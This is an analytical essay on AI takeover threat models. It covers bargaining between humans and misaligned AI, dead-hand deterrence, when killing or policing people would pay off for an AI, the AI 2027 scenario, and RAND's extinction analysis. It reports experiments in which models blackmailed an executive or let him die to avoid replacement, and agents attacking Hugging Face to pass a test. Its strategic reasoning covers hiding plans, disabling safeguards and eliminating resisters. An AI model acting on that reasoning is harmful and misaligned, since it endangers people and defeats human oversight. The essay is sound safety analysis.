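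There is also evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups all needed food, land and safety, and they could not make many copies of themselves, as an AI could.

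### What people could offer

People own nearly all the computers, so at first they could sell those to the AIs. After that, they would need to offer their labor. Salib and Goldstein think AIs could still benefit from hiring people even if AIs did every job better. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computing power. Controlling robots to maintain its servers would use computing power it would rather spend on primes, so it hires people.

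This works only if keeping people alive doesn't use up something the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a more capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. On Earth, though, more fusion power means more waste heat, so a planet cool enough to live on would become the scarce resource.

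The work also might not pay enough to live on. An AI might gain by hiring a person for one unit of energy a day, but a person who needs three units to survive couldn't live on that wage.

### Early deals and threats

People might get better terms by making deals before an AI is strong. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting would get it 4% of the original resources on average. An offer of 10% would be worth more to it, even if it thought there was only a 50% chance that people would keep their promise. In return, the AI might admit that its goals differ from its developer's, or help to check other AIs.

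The main difficulty in reaching a settlement is making promises believable. The AI may have no way to check what people tell it, and its developer might delete it before it receives what it was promised. An AI that accepts a deal today may also break it once it can win. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, though it studies bargaining among AIs. People would benefit only if they could verify such a commitment themselves.

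People could also try to make war more damaging. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over. Losing that production would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people. In the bargaining model, people with a 1% chance of winning can get at most about 2% of the resources if war destroys 1% of them. If they could credibly threaten to destroy 30%, they could get up to about 31%.

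An AI would try to disable the system first, or wait until it had chip factories that people couldn't reach. People would also have to live with the risk of the system going off by mistake. To secure people a large share in a settlement, the system would need to be able to destroy a great deal. Even all the world's nuclear weapons might not be enough against an AI with equipment spread across the planet.

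A patient AI might respond to threats differently. A three-year delay would deprive it of less than a billionth of what it could ever reach, which would hardly matter. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would matter at least a thousand times more. It would therefore choose between war and peace mainly by which was less likely to end in its defeat. Even a tiny chance that people could win a war would favour peace if they posed little danger when left alone, but the AI could favour war if they might build a rival superintelligence.

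### When one side is much stronger

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. He says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The largest share people can demand approaches zero as $d$ and their chance of winning both approach zero. Salib and Goldstein say of rights for an AI that strong, "We are dead either way." That goes too far, since an AI might spare people for reasons other than fear or profit, but bargaining wouldn't save them.

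They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point. It would need to win quickly, with almost no risk and little damage, and have no use for human work. Granting it rights could help it get there, because it could use its earnings to become stronger. They would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and they argue that rights are still worth the risk because conflict is practically certain without rights. That conclusion depends heavily on their original game. If people could control an AI without giving it rights, letting it build up wealth might create the danger that rights are meant to prevent.

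A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein's paper doubts that human-level AI spans a wide range of capability. If AIs went from weak to overwhelmingly strong within months, they would have a reason to bargain with people only briefly. Another commenter objects that neither humanity nor AI would act as a single party. That could help if some AIs sided with people, but it would also let any one government or company start the war that everyone else was trying to avoid.

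## Would an AI kill people who resist, or control them by other means?

An AI that can't reach a settlement with people, or is too strong to need one, can ignore those who resist, persuade them or buy them off, police them so closely that they can't do it much harm, or kill them. Killing probably makes the most sense when people could still defeat the AI but it is strong enough to strike first. A weaker AI would usually do better to stay hidden, and a much stronger one could keep itself safe without killing anyone.

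### How the choice changes with power

Suppose people have a chance $r$ of eventually stopping the AI if it doesn't attack them, and a chance $q$ of stopping it if it tries to kill them. An AI that cared only about its own survival should attack when $q<r$. The invented figures in this table show how the comparison could change as an AI gains power.

| The AI's power | Chance that people stop it if it doesn't attack ($r$) | Chance that people stop it if it attacks ($q$) | What the AI would probably do |
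|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than humanity | 50% | 95% | Hide, persuade people and pay for help |
| Roughly equal | 30% | 15% | Kill, or threaten to |
| Dominant | One in a million | One in ten million | Whatever it slightly prefers |

A weak AI can't ignore people, because they run its power stations and could switch it off. It has no police force to control them, but it can use persuasion and money. It might be able to kill a great many people with an engineered virus, but the survivors would look for whoever released it, and the AI would lose workers it depended on.

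When people and the AI are about equally powerful, persuasion works less well because people know they have an enemy, and the AI can't police land it doesn't control. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano writes that an AI at this stage may kill people to carry out threats it made to get them to back down, or because it has no other way to make sure they aren't a danger. Ryan Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill more people, to improve their chances of winning. In his notes for Redwood Research, he adds that an AI that had taken over but still felt slightly threatened might kill most people to hold on to power. Both mean AIs that are strong enough to fight for power but weak compared with a superintelligence that rules the world.

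Human resistance poses much less of a threat to a dominant AI. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on defence and still have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of people seriously inconveniencing it. Killing everyone would then improve its prospects by less than a billionth. Even a slight concern for humans could outweigh that gain, but an AI with no such concern might still kill people for it.

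The number of AIs may matter as well as their power. One of Greenblatt's readers doubts this, arguing that mass killing would help almost any AI too weak to ignore humanity. Greenblatt replies that killing might help one AI even if it wouldn't help another in a different situation. If each of 20 rogue AIs had an independent 5% chance of being in a situation where killing would help it, the chance that at least one was would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

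### Survivors who could build a rival

If Nate Soares is right that people might build a rival superintelligence, even a dominant AI would have a reason to kill them. The AI could instead try to protect everything it owned from whatever they built, or watch them closely enough to catch any attempt, even as they tried to fool the monitors. Soares expects both to be harder than taking people's bodies apart.

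A commenter objects that a superintelligence would be far better than people at building the next one, so it should worry mainly about its own successors. Someone replies that both its successors and people could be a problem. The first commenter concedes that people would remain a threat if AI progress slowed soon after the first superintelligence, because a latecomer could then catch up.

The danger a rival AI poses to the first one depends on how far ahead the first one is. If the first AI's industry doubled every 1.2 years, as Damon Binder estimates, it would grow about 300-fold in ten years. A rival built after a decade would have to overcome that lead, while one built within a few months might be nearly as strong. The first AI's motive to kill people is therefore strongest early on, when it is also least able to watch everyone.

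The AI might not have to watch everyone, though. Another commenter suggests that destroying technology would be easier than killing people, since eight billion people living like cavemen couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter adds that most people would probably die anyway without global supply chains. But the AI could instead seize only the large data centres and the few factories that make the most advanced chips, leaving farms and hospitals alone. Most of the chips people still had would wear out within several years. An AI strong enough to hold those sites could probably prevent anyone from building a rival, at far less risk to people than Soares suggests.

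### Why coups rarely kill many people

Greenblatt finds the analogy to human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people, moderately persuasive. Keeping a coup bloodless is often the plotters' best strategy, and he thinks the same applies to AI. Fewer people will fight if they don't believe they are fighting for their lives. Some may even help, which matters if the AI needs human allies for a while.

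Several commenters reply that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI doesn't need anyone to rule. Greenblatt points out that rulers of countries that live off minerals don't need many citizens either. But those rulers have to sell the minerals, and another commenter notes that foreign governments have imposed sanctions on regimes for killing even a few thousand people. Sanctions wouldn't affect an AI that no longer traded with people.

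The comparison with coups therefore works best for an AI that still depends on people. Such an AI would have much the same reasons to avoid a massacre as a general leading a coup. Once robots did all the work, those reasons would mostly disappear, but people would probably be much less dangerous to it by then.

Greenblatt also asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. The answer depends on what it is afraid of. If it fears an army that needs fuel, food and spare parts, killing 30% of people might cause enough chaos to stop the army, and killing more might add little. Preventing a rival superintelligence is different. Suppose that 20 separate groups could each build one, and that killing a share $k$ of humanity at random gives the AI a chance $k$ of wiping out each group. The chance that at least one group survives is

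$$1-k^{20}.$$

The chance that at least one group capable of creating a rival survives is almost 100% if the AI kills 30% of people at random, 88% if it kills 90%, and still 18% if it kills 99%. Random killing is therefore a very poor way to prevent a rival unless it kills nearly everyone. An AI that knew who the groups were could target them instead, leaving most people in much less danger.

Nuclear weapons have a similar drawback for an AI. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes fears that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders, as long as it had enough robots, power and factories left to rebuild. Competing AIs would be more tempted to do this, because each might worry that another would move first. But Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, including fewer than a billion people directly. That would leave at least six billion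 survivors, some of whom might work out who was responsible.

### A guard for every person

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that a society of AIs would have the resources to post several superintelligent guards for every human, look after people, and control the technology around them. He expects the guards to take few resources compared with what people's bodies need, and fewer still compared with a trillionth of everything the AIs had. The AIs would already have secure robots elsewhere and would just need more of them.

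This is convincing for a mature robot economy but not for a new one. If each person had three guards that used as much power as a human body, about 100 watts each, then guarding eight billion people would take

$$8\times10^{9}\times3\times100\text{ W}=2.4\text{ terawatts},$$

or 12% of the energy people use today. The robots would be a bigger problem. At Binder's price of $30,000, even one for each person would be worth $240 trillion, more than two years of today's world output. After output had doubled six times, the same robots would take about two weeks to produce.

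An AI wouldn't need many guards if it used cameras, controlled the power supply and watched only people with dangerous skills. But such limited policing would leave gaps, which are more dangerous to a weaker AI. So it is hardest to spare resources for policing while people can still threaten the AI, which is also when it has the strongest strategic reason to kill them.

If an AI policed people by moving them into camps or cutting off their electricity, many could die of hunger or disease even if it aimed to keep them alive.

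### The ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States decides not to slow down, and almost everyone dies. The story follows an AI from weakness to complete dominance.

By December 2027, an AI called Agent-5 is advising powerful American officials. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains power through ordinary politics, by giving excellent advice and trading favours. It uses tactics like blackmailing an official only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. A Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans.

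In 2029, both countries replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, though both countries believe it will serve everybody. Most people now live on a generous basic income or pretend to do their old jobs. They know they would lose a war with the AIs, but few would resist in any case, because the AIs control their political institutions. People trust the AIs more with each week that nothing terrible happens.

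By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones set aside for them. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around the residents for about three months, then decides they are too much in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. Greenblatt would still count these people as dead unless somebody eventually ran the copies.

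Consensus-1 doesn't kill people to win. Greenblatt observes that by the time it kills them, the killing makes almost no difference to its chances of taking over. Killing earlier would have made the outcome less certain and could have provoked a stronger response, so the AI did better by waiting while its power grew. The deaths are more like those caused by industrial expansion than those in a war. Staying peaceful doesn't save anyone in this story, because people who never fought back die too.

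The story also skips the most dangerous stage in the table, open conflict, in which Agent-5 might have killed to survive. Agent-5 goes straight from hiding to dominance. That may be realistic if an AI can win everyone's trust, but an AI exposed halfway through would face a much harder choice.

Consensus-1 may have been able to control people instead of killing them. At the end of 2028, the AIs' factories are making a million robots a month. If production doubled every year, they would make about 30 million more by mid-2030, or one for every 250 people. That is far fewer than Shulman's guards, but the robot economy in the story grows faster than this. An AI that had already captured governments and the media would also need much less force than an invader. The killing follows mostly from the story's assumption that the AI's goals include almost no concern for people.

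Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the biological attack is far from certain to work if people have powerful AI too. He wants individuals to have AIs that run on their own computers and are loyal only to them. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo replies that people in the race ending never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He adds that a smaller company might learn how in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain, the leading company in the story, or its AIs might sabotage the work.

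Buterin's objection matters even if his defences aren't perfect, because vaccines, air filters and better ways to spot new diseases would still make a biological attack more likely to fail. An AI that could safely wait would have less reason to attack. But if it expected the defences to keep improving, it might attack sooner, like a state that fears it is losing its advantage.

### What human mass killing suggests

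Human governments face a similar choice between controlling their opponents and killing them. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), in an early version of *Strategic Mass Killings*, cite about 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War that killed between 12 and 25 million civilians. They also summarise earlier research, which found that governments carry out nearly all mass killings and that rebels kill more civilians when they are strong or have just won a battle. This seems to contradict Christiano and Greenblatt, because it suggests that among humans the stronger side does most of the killing.

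The likely explanation is that weak rebels can't kill on that scale. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018) explain in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* that scholars commonly expect mass killing when a government fears for its survival and has the soldiers and organisation to do it. An AI might need much less organisation, because an engineered virus could let it kill millions long before it had anything like an army. If so, the human record is a poor reason to expect weak AIs to be less deadly.

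#### Guerrilla wars

Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay's *Draining the Sea* (2004) covers 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. Its statistical analysis strongly supports the idea that governments often use mass killing as a deliberate strategy against guerrillas. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly, and they often rely on local civilians for supplies. A government that can't find the fighters may attack the people who support them instead.

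An AI at war with scattered saboteurs might resort to massacres, especially if it couldn't tell who was helping them. It would have much less reason to do so if it could track almost everyone through phones and cameras, because it could then pick out the saboteurs. It could also cut off their electricity and computers, though a long blackout might kill more people than a massacre.

Attacking civilians can also create more enemies. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes says most writers on guerrilla war think indiscriminate violence backfires, but points out that it has sometimes worked. He studies how the British defeated the Boers in South Africa between 1899 and 1902. The British burned farms and moved civilians into camps, where tens of thousands died, mostly of disease. An AI would have less reason than the British to worry about making enemies if it expected to kill everyone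 who might become one. If it could kill only some people, the backlash would matter a great deal.

#### Resources and the value of workers

In the published version of *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner treat mass killing as a calculation about sharing wealth. A ruling group has to give some of the country's income to its opponents, and a larger group of opponents gets more. Killing opponents lets the rulers keep a larger share, but the country loses what the victims would have produced.

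A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose natural resources bring in $R$ a year, the population is $N$, and each person produces $\beta$. The rulers have to give each opponent a fraction $\lambda$ of an equal share of all income. Killing an opponent then saves the rulers $\lambda(R/N+\beta)$ but loses them $\beta$. If they kill the whole opposing group, they come out ahead when

$$\lambda\frac{R}{N}>(1-\lambda)\beta.$$

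For example, suppose resources bring in $20,000 a person and opponents get half of an equal share. The left side is then $10,000. If each person produces $30,000, the right side is $15,000, so the rulers lose by killing opponents. If each person produces only $5,000, the right side is $2,500, so the rulers gain by killing them.

Esteban and colleagues predict more mass killing where resource income is high and labour is unproductive. Using data on countries and ethnic groups, they find support for the role of resource income from oil, gas and diamonds. This may be the most worrying finding about humans to apply to AI, because in a fully automated economy people's work could be worth almost nothing to the AI, so $\beta$ would be close to zero. Killing people would then increase the AI's wealth if it would otherwise have to give them anything. The gain would be tiny for an AI with vast resources,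 but large for one that was still short of energy and land.

The model also implies that forcing a bad government to treat a minority better can make killing more attractive, because each victim would otherwise have received more. A rule that gave everyone a generous share of what robots produced could have the same effect if a misaligned AI were able to break it. The 2010 version of the model is more reassuring in one respect, because killing is more attractive to a weak state, and an AI that ran the world's industry and police would be strong.

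They also note that mass killing occurred in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, but in none of 23 wars between states. They argue that the two groups in a civil war will have to share a country afterwards, so each gains if the other is smaller. An AI and humanity would have to share a planet, which makes their conflict more like a civil war. The comparison is far from exact, since the period leaves out the Second World War and an AI might not have to share anything.

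People also fight harder when losing would mean being massacred, as in a divided society where either side would kill the other after winning. People who expected an AI to kill them would likewise have less reason to surrender, so the AI would have a good reason to hide such a plan or to promise convincingly that it has none.

#### Violent and peaceful uprisings

The research closest to the question of resistance is Perkoski and Chenoweth's study of 308 uprisings between 1955 and 2013 that tried to overthrow a government, expel a foreign army or win independence. Government forces carried out a mass killing, defined as deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in a sustained event, in 92 of the 135 violent uprisings (68%) and 40 of the 173 mostly nonviolent ones (23%).

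That difference doesn't prove that taking up arms causes governments to kill. People may turn to violence because their government is already brutal. In Syria, about 2,000 people reportedly died between March and August 2011, while the protests were still mostly peaceful. More than 8,000 died in the first half of 2012, after most of the opposition had taken up arms. Perkoski and Chenoweth try to allow for such differences by comparing uprisings with similar goals, governments and other conditions, and still find that peaceful ones are about three times less likely to face mass killing. They also fitted their statistical models to uprisings before 2000 and tested them on later ones. Neither step can rule out that protesters choose peaceful methods where they expect to survive.

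They suggest that leaders feel less need to kill when they can step down without fearing for their lives. This might apply to an AI, but different acts would threaten it. An engineer who switches off a data centre hurts nobody but could be far more dangerous to an AI than an armed crowd, so avoiding violence might not be enough to reassure it.

Chenoweth and Perkoski's *States are Far Less Likely to Engage in Mass Violence* also notes that leaders may hold back because troops could refuse to fire on unarmed people. In Serbia in 2000, several hundred thousand protesters filled Belgrade, and police and soldiers disobeyed orders to shoot. Peaceful movements that won over some of the armed forces had up to 88% lower odds of a mass killing. The risk of disobedience would probably protect people from an AI that relied on human soldiers, but not from one with drones that always obeyed it. If the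 AI relied on other AIs, the protection would depend largely on whether they shared its goals.

When a foreign state supported only the rebels in an uprising, the government was nearly 25 times as likely to commit a mass killing. That figure must refer to odds, since a 23% chance can't grow 25-fold. Multiplying the odds by 25 would raise a 23% chance to about 88%. Foreign states may choose to help where a massacre already looks likely, so their help may cause only part of this increase. Still, the pattern suggests a risk in getting help from a rival AI. The help would leave people better armed, but it would also give the first AI more reason to see them as a serious threat.

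### Experiments on current models

Experiments can test whether existing AIs will harm someone who stands in their way. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one test, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

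In another test, an executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and models could let him die by canceling the automatic call for help. A majority were willing to do so when he planned to replace them and his plans conflicted with the goal they had been given.

Both situations were highly artificial. The researchers invented the people and emails, placed the damaging information where the model would find it, and left it few other ways to achieve its goal. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Models may behave better when they think they are being tested. The runs could also have differed in other ways that affected both the model's belief and its behavior.

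The results show that some models would harm a person to avoid replacement, at least in a fictional scenario designed to elicit such behavior. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. Blackmail was also the kind of pressure a weak AI might use while it still depended on people. No model in these tests could have policed anyone, let alone taken over, so the experiments can't show which option a much stronger AI would choose. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

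## Does resistance lead to either few deaths or extinction?

The researcher John-Clark Levin thinks an AI takeover would probably end with either few deaths or extinction, largely because people would fight back. He wrote this in autumn 2025 in response to Greenblatt's notes and published it in 2026. He gives only an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people.

His case is strongest for an AI that becomes overwhelmingly powerful and doesn't value human life at all. A weaker AI, or one that cares slightly about people, might kill a large share of humanity and leave the rest alive.

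### Why Levin expects one extreme or the other

Levin doubts that people would die passively as factories heated the planet. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately. To prevent that, the AI would have to take away all their power almost instantly. It would also have to care about people just enough to choose a bloodless takeover, but so little that it then let billions die as a side effect. Levin considers that combination unlikely, and he thinks a bloodless takeover is probably harder than a lethal one.

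If people fought the AI, they would either defeat it before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and lets the rest live, because the survivors would have to cause so little trouble that the AI tolerated them indefinitely.

Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed and drug factories shut down, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Against an AI, people would depend on armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains. He thinks that if those failed, nothing would stop engineered diseases or self-assembling robots from killing everyone.

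Killing about half of humanity would also require an unusual match between an AI's capabilities and its goals. Levin compares this to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and he says roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a small range of speeds and angles would kill about half. Similarly, electronics can survive in many climates that people can't, so an AI that reshaped the planet would be unlikely to leave it just habitable enough for half of humanity. A superintelligence might eventually be able to kill trillions of people, far more than are alive.

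Finally, Levin argues that an AI might not act rationally. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they are usually hallucinating, behaving psychotically or playing a malicious character. A future AI might therefore try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself, for instance after a physics experiment upset its whole understanding of the world.

### Would people fight in time?

People don't always revolt against what is killing them. Famine in the 1840s killed about a million of Ireland's roughly eight and a half million people, but the rising of 1848 was tiny. Tens of millions of people starved in China around 1960, but no revolt overthrew the government. Hungry people are often too weak to organise, and may disagree about who is to blame.

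Waste heat might give people even less warning, because it would do little harm until the last few doublings of energy use. People who trusted the forecasts could act early, but they would have to convince everyone else while the damage was still small.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) suggests that an AI could also manipulate the media until people didn't resist at all. But if nobody resisted and the AI didn't care about them, its industry would probably kill everyone eventually. So this objection weakens Levin's reasoning more than his prediction.

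Surrender is a more serious problem for the prediction. The Observatory points out that conquerors seldom have to kill everyone to gain control. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 people, and the total for all five days of fighting was still below 0.1% of the population. An AI could likewise destroy one city and accept the surrender of the rest.

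However, surrender only protects those whom the victor is willing to leave alive. The German occupiers and their collaborators later sent about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands to their deaths. The Observatory's main worry is similar, because an AI in control could kill people later, by any method and at any pace. Resistance that ended in surrender could therefore lead to few deaths, many deaths, or extinction, depending on the AI's goals afterwards.

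### When a slight concern would save people

An AI seems more likely to kill people during a takeover and spare the survivors than to follow Levin's scenario, in which it spares people during the takeover and lets them die later. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that an extremely small motive to spare people could be enough to save them from industrial expansion, but probably wouldn't stop an AI from killing them to take power.

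Suppose that killing a billion people would raise an AI's chance of winning from 90% to 95%. Sparing them would mean giving up 5% of everything it could hope to gain. If it could later protect the survivors by giving up one billionth of its resources, sparing the billion people would require a motive 50 million times as strong as protecting the survivors would.

| How much the AI cares about human survival | If killing people would help it take over | Once it has full control |
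|---|---|---|
| Not at all | It kills them | It lets its industry kill the rest |
| Slightly | It kills them | It keeps the survivors alive |
| Very strongly | It looks for another way | It keeps everyone alive |

An AI in the middle row could kill billions and then protect everyone who was left. Greenblatt's estimates suggest this level of concern could be common. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85% and of a much stronger one at 30%, which leaves 55% for only a small motive. In many of those cases, killing wouldn't help the AI win, so few people would die. But when it did help, the AI would have no reason to kill the survivors once they stopped being dangerous.

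An AI that didn't care about people might also take over peacefully because that was the safest way to win, roughly as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. All or nearly all people could then die without fighting back, even though the AI never had the finely balanced concern that Levin considers necessary.

### Do defences fail all at once?

A pandemic can get much worse when hospitals fill up, but the change is less abrupt than Levin's comparison suggests. Suppose a disease kills 1% of patients who get a hospital bed and 10% of those who don't. If there are twice as many patients as beds, 5.5% of patients die. If there are ten times as many, 9.1% die. Even if every hospital closes, 90% survive. Losing a defence exposes people to the full danger, which may or may not kill them all.

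Genocides also show that people can lose their protection without all being killed. Nazi Germany murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews before the Allies defeated it. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered most of the country's Tutsi in about 100 days and stopped when a rebel army won the war. Both outcomes fall between few deaths and extinction, even though the killers wanted to leave nobody alive. But in both cases, another army was strong enough to stop them. If an AI had beaten every army on Earth, perhaps only another AI could stop it.

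Levin's argument is therefore more convincing after a worldwide defeat than after the collapse of one country or one kind of defence.

### What plane crashes can show

Accident records support part of the comparison. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied 568 accidents involving American airlines between 1983 and 2000, and about 96% of the people on board survived. In the 26 most serious accidents, about 56% survived, but this is an average, and the survival rate could have varied widely from crash to crash.

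Some recent crashes fit Levin's pattern. A Jeju Air crash in December 2024 killed 179 of the 181 people on board, and an Air India crash in June 2025 killed 241 of 242. But an Azerbaijan Airlines crash in December 2024 killed 38 of 67, and a 1989 crash at Sioux City, Iowa, killed 112 of 296. Some fatal crashes therefore leave many survivors, though these examples can't establish how often a fatal crash kills everyone.

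The bigger weakness of the plane crash analogy is that passengers are all in the same crash, while humanity is spread across many countries, climates and islands. Suppose there are 20 regions with equal populations, each with an even chance of losing everyone. If one event decides the fate of all 20, either everybody dies or nobody does. If the regions' fates are independent, there is about a 99% chance that between five and 15 of them are wiped out, so humanity as a whole almost certainly avoids an all-or-nothing outcome even though each region has one.

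How closely the regions' fates are linked depends on how the AI attacks. Releasing a virus in every major airport or heating the whole planet would link them closely. An AI that fought for control of one continent, or cut off electricity only to countries that resisted it, would probably cause very uneven losses.

Levin's point about enormous destructive power has a similar limit, because an AI's capacity to kill isn't the only thing that determines how many people it would kill. Suppose that capacity could be anything from a thousand people to a quadrillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. Only two of the 12 factors of ten in that range lie between 1% of humanity and all of it, so partial outcomes would have a one in six chance if the AI killed as many people as it could. But it might kill fewer. Governments have had thousands of nuclear weapons for decades, and nobody has used one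 in war since 1945.

### An AI that behaves irrationally

The largest recent incident doesn't fit Levin's picture of irrational AI very well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass a test, and they shared tools and divided the work sensibly. Some of their beliefs may have been wrong, but they weren't motivated by hatred of people.

Even if Levin is right about future AIs, irrationality doesn't clearly support the view that the outcome would be either few deaths or extinction. An erratic AI might attack when it had nothing to gain, and threats or offers might not stop it. But killing everyone would probably take a long and careful campaign, and an erratic AI could abandon it or destroy its own power supply halfway through. Irrationality could therefore make mass death more likely and extinction less likely once an attack had begun.

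### Where the deaths might stop

People could defeat the AI and still suffer terrible losses. The Soviet Union helped win the Second World War but lost about 27 million people, around one in seven. A losing AI might release a virus to save itself, or people might shut down power grids to defeat it. Greenblatt points out that some precautions could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they didn't prevent a later takeover.

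Nuclear war could also stop well short of extinction, if Greenblatt is right that it would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Whether the rest lived would depend on who won and whether anyone could still grow and transport enough food. If people won, the toll would stay between few deaths and extinction. If an AI won, the survivors' fate would depend more on how much it cared about them than on how many there were.

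Resistance could also be regional. If countries with a fifth of the world's people fought and lost 90% of their populations, while everyone else surrendered, 18% of humanity would die. An AI might prefer this to killing everyone, because the example could persuade others to give up. The death toll would stay at that level only if the AI kept its promise to spare those who surrendered, or had no use for their land.

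Slow loss of habitat is less likely to stop after killing only part of the population. As farmland disappeared and food became more expensive, the poorest people could die first, without enough others recognizing a single threat to unite against. But if the AI's industry kept doubling, the harm would soon reach everyone else. The deaths would stop only if people slowed the industry's growth, the growth reached a limit, or the AI chose to protect the survivors.

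Shelters are one way it could do that. In a comment on his notes, Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build them, then pause if necessary while it moved people in. An AI that wasn't willing to pause might save only some people. For example, if it could shelter 100 million people a month and had two years before the heat became deadly, it would save 2.4 billion, or 30% of humanity. Those people would be almost powerless, so the AI would have little reason to kill them afterwards.

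Greenblatt also considers AIs that don't want rapid industrial growth. Survivors would need much less protection from these AIs. But if several AIs held power, one that did want to expand could make Earth uninhabitable unless the others stopped it.

Levin's definition obscures one of these outcomes by grouping extinction with cases in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions. This grouping makes sense if the question is whether people have a future worth having. But if a few million people survived in shelters, humanity would not be extinct, and their descendants could in principle be far more numerous.

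### How hard is it to kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer explains the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the full report.

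Existing nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause extinction. There are more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. Even if an AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. But The Debrief quotes RAND's Edward Geist as saying that a country could plausibly build an arsenal that could cause extinction if it really wanted to. An AI with its own factories might be able to do the same.

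Disease is more dangerous. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. But a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and he estimates that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. An AI would have to kill more than 99.99994% of eight billion people to leave fewer than 5,000. Many people would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so the AI would need to find them and infect or kill them some other way. The full report neither rules out that an AI could do this nor calls it likely.

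An AI could also combine methods. RAND suggests that a pathogen wouldn't need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres. If three methods each killed 99% of those still alive, about 8,000 people would be left, and a fourth would reduce that to 80. This calculation assumes the methods are independent, which they wouldn't really be, because people on a remote island might escape the disease, the bombs and the food shortages for the same reason. If a million people lived where none of the methods could reach, they would survive however many times the AI repeated them, though RAND warns that a later natural disaster could wipe out a small population.

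Heating the planet would leave fewer places to hide. Ordinary climate change probably wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. People would have a real chance to stop the AI while it was making them. The report accepts that the gases are a true extinction threat, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in producing them.

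RAND concludes that to cause extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running after its human maintainers died. The last requirement is especially important because, with today's infrastructure, killing most people would probably shut down the AI too.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to three methods chosen by people much less intelligent than it. A commenter replies that critics should then describe a method that would work. The Observatory answers that control makes killing much easier, since an AI that ruled everyone could order some people to kill others or trick them into building weapons. That makes sense, but the AI would still have to gain control first and find anyone who escaped its control.

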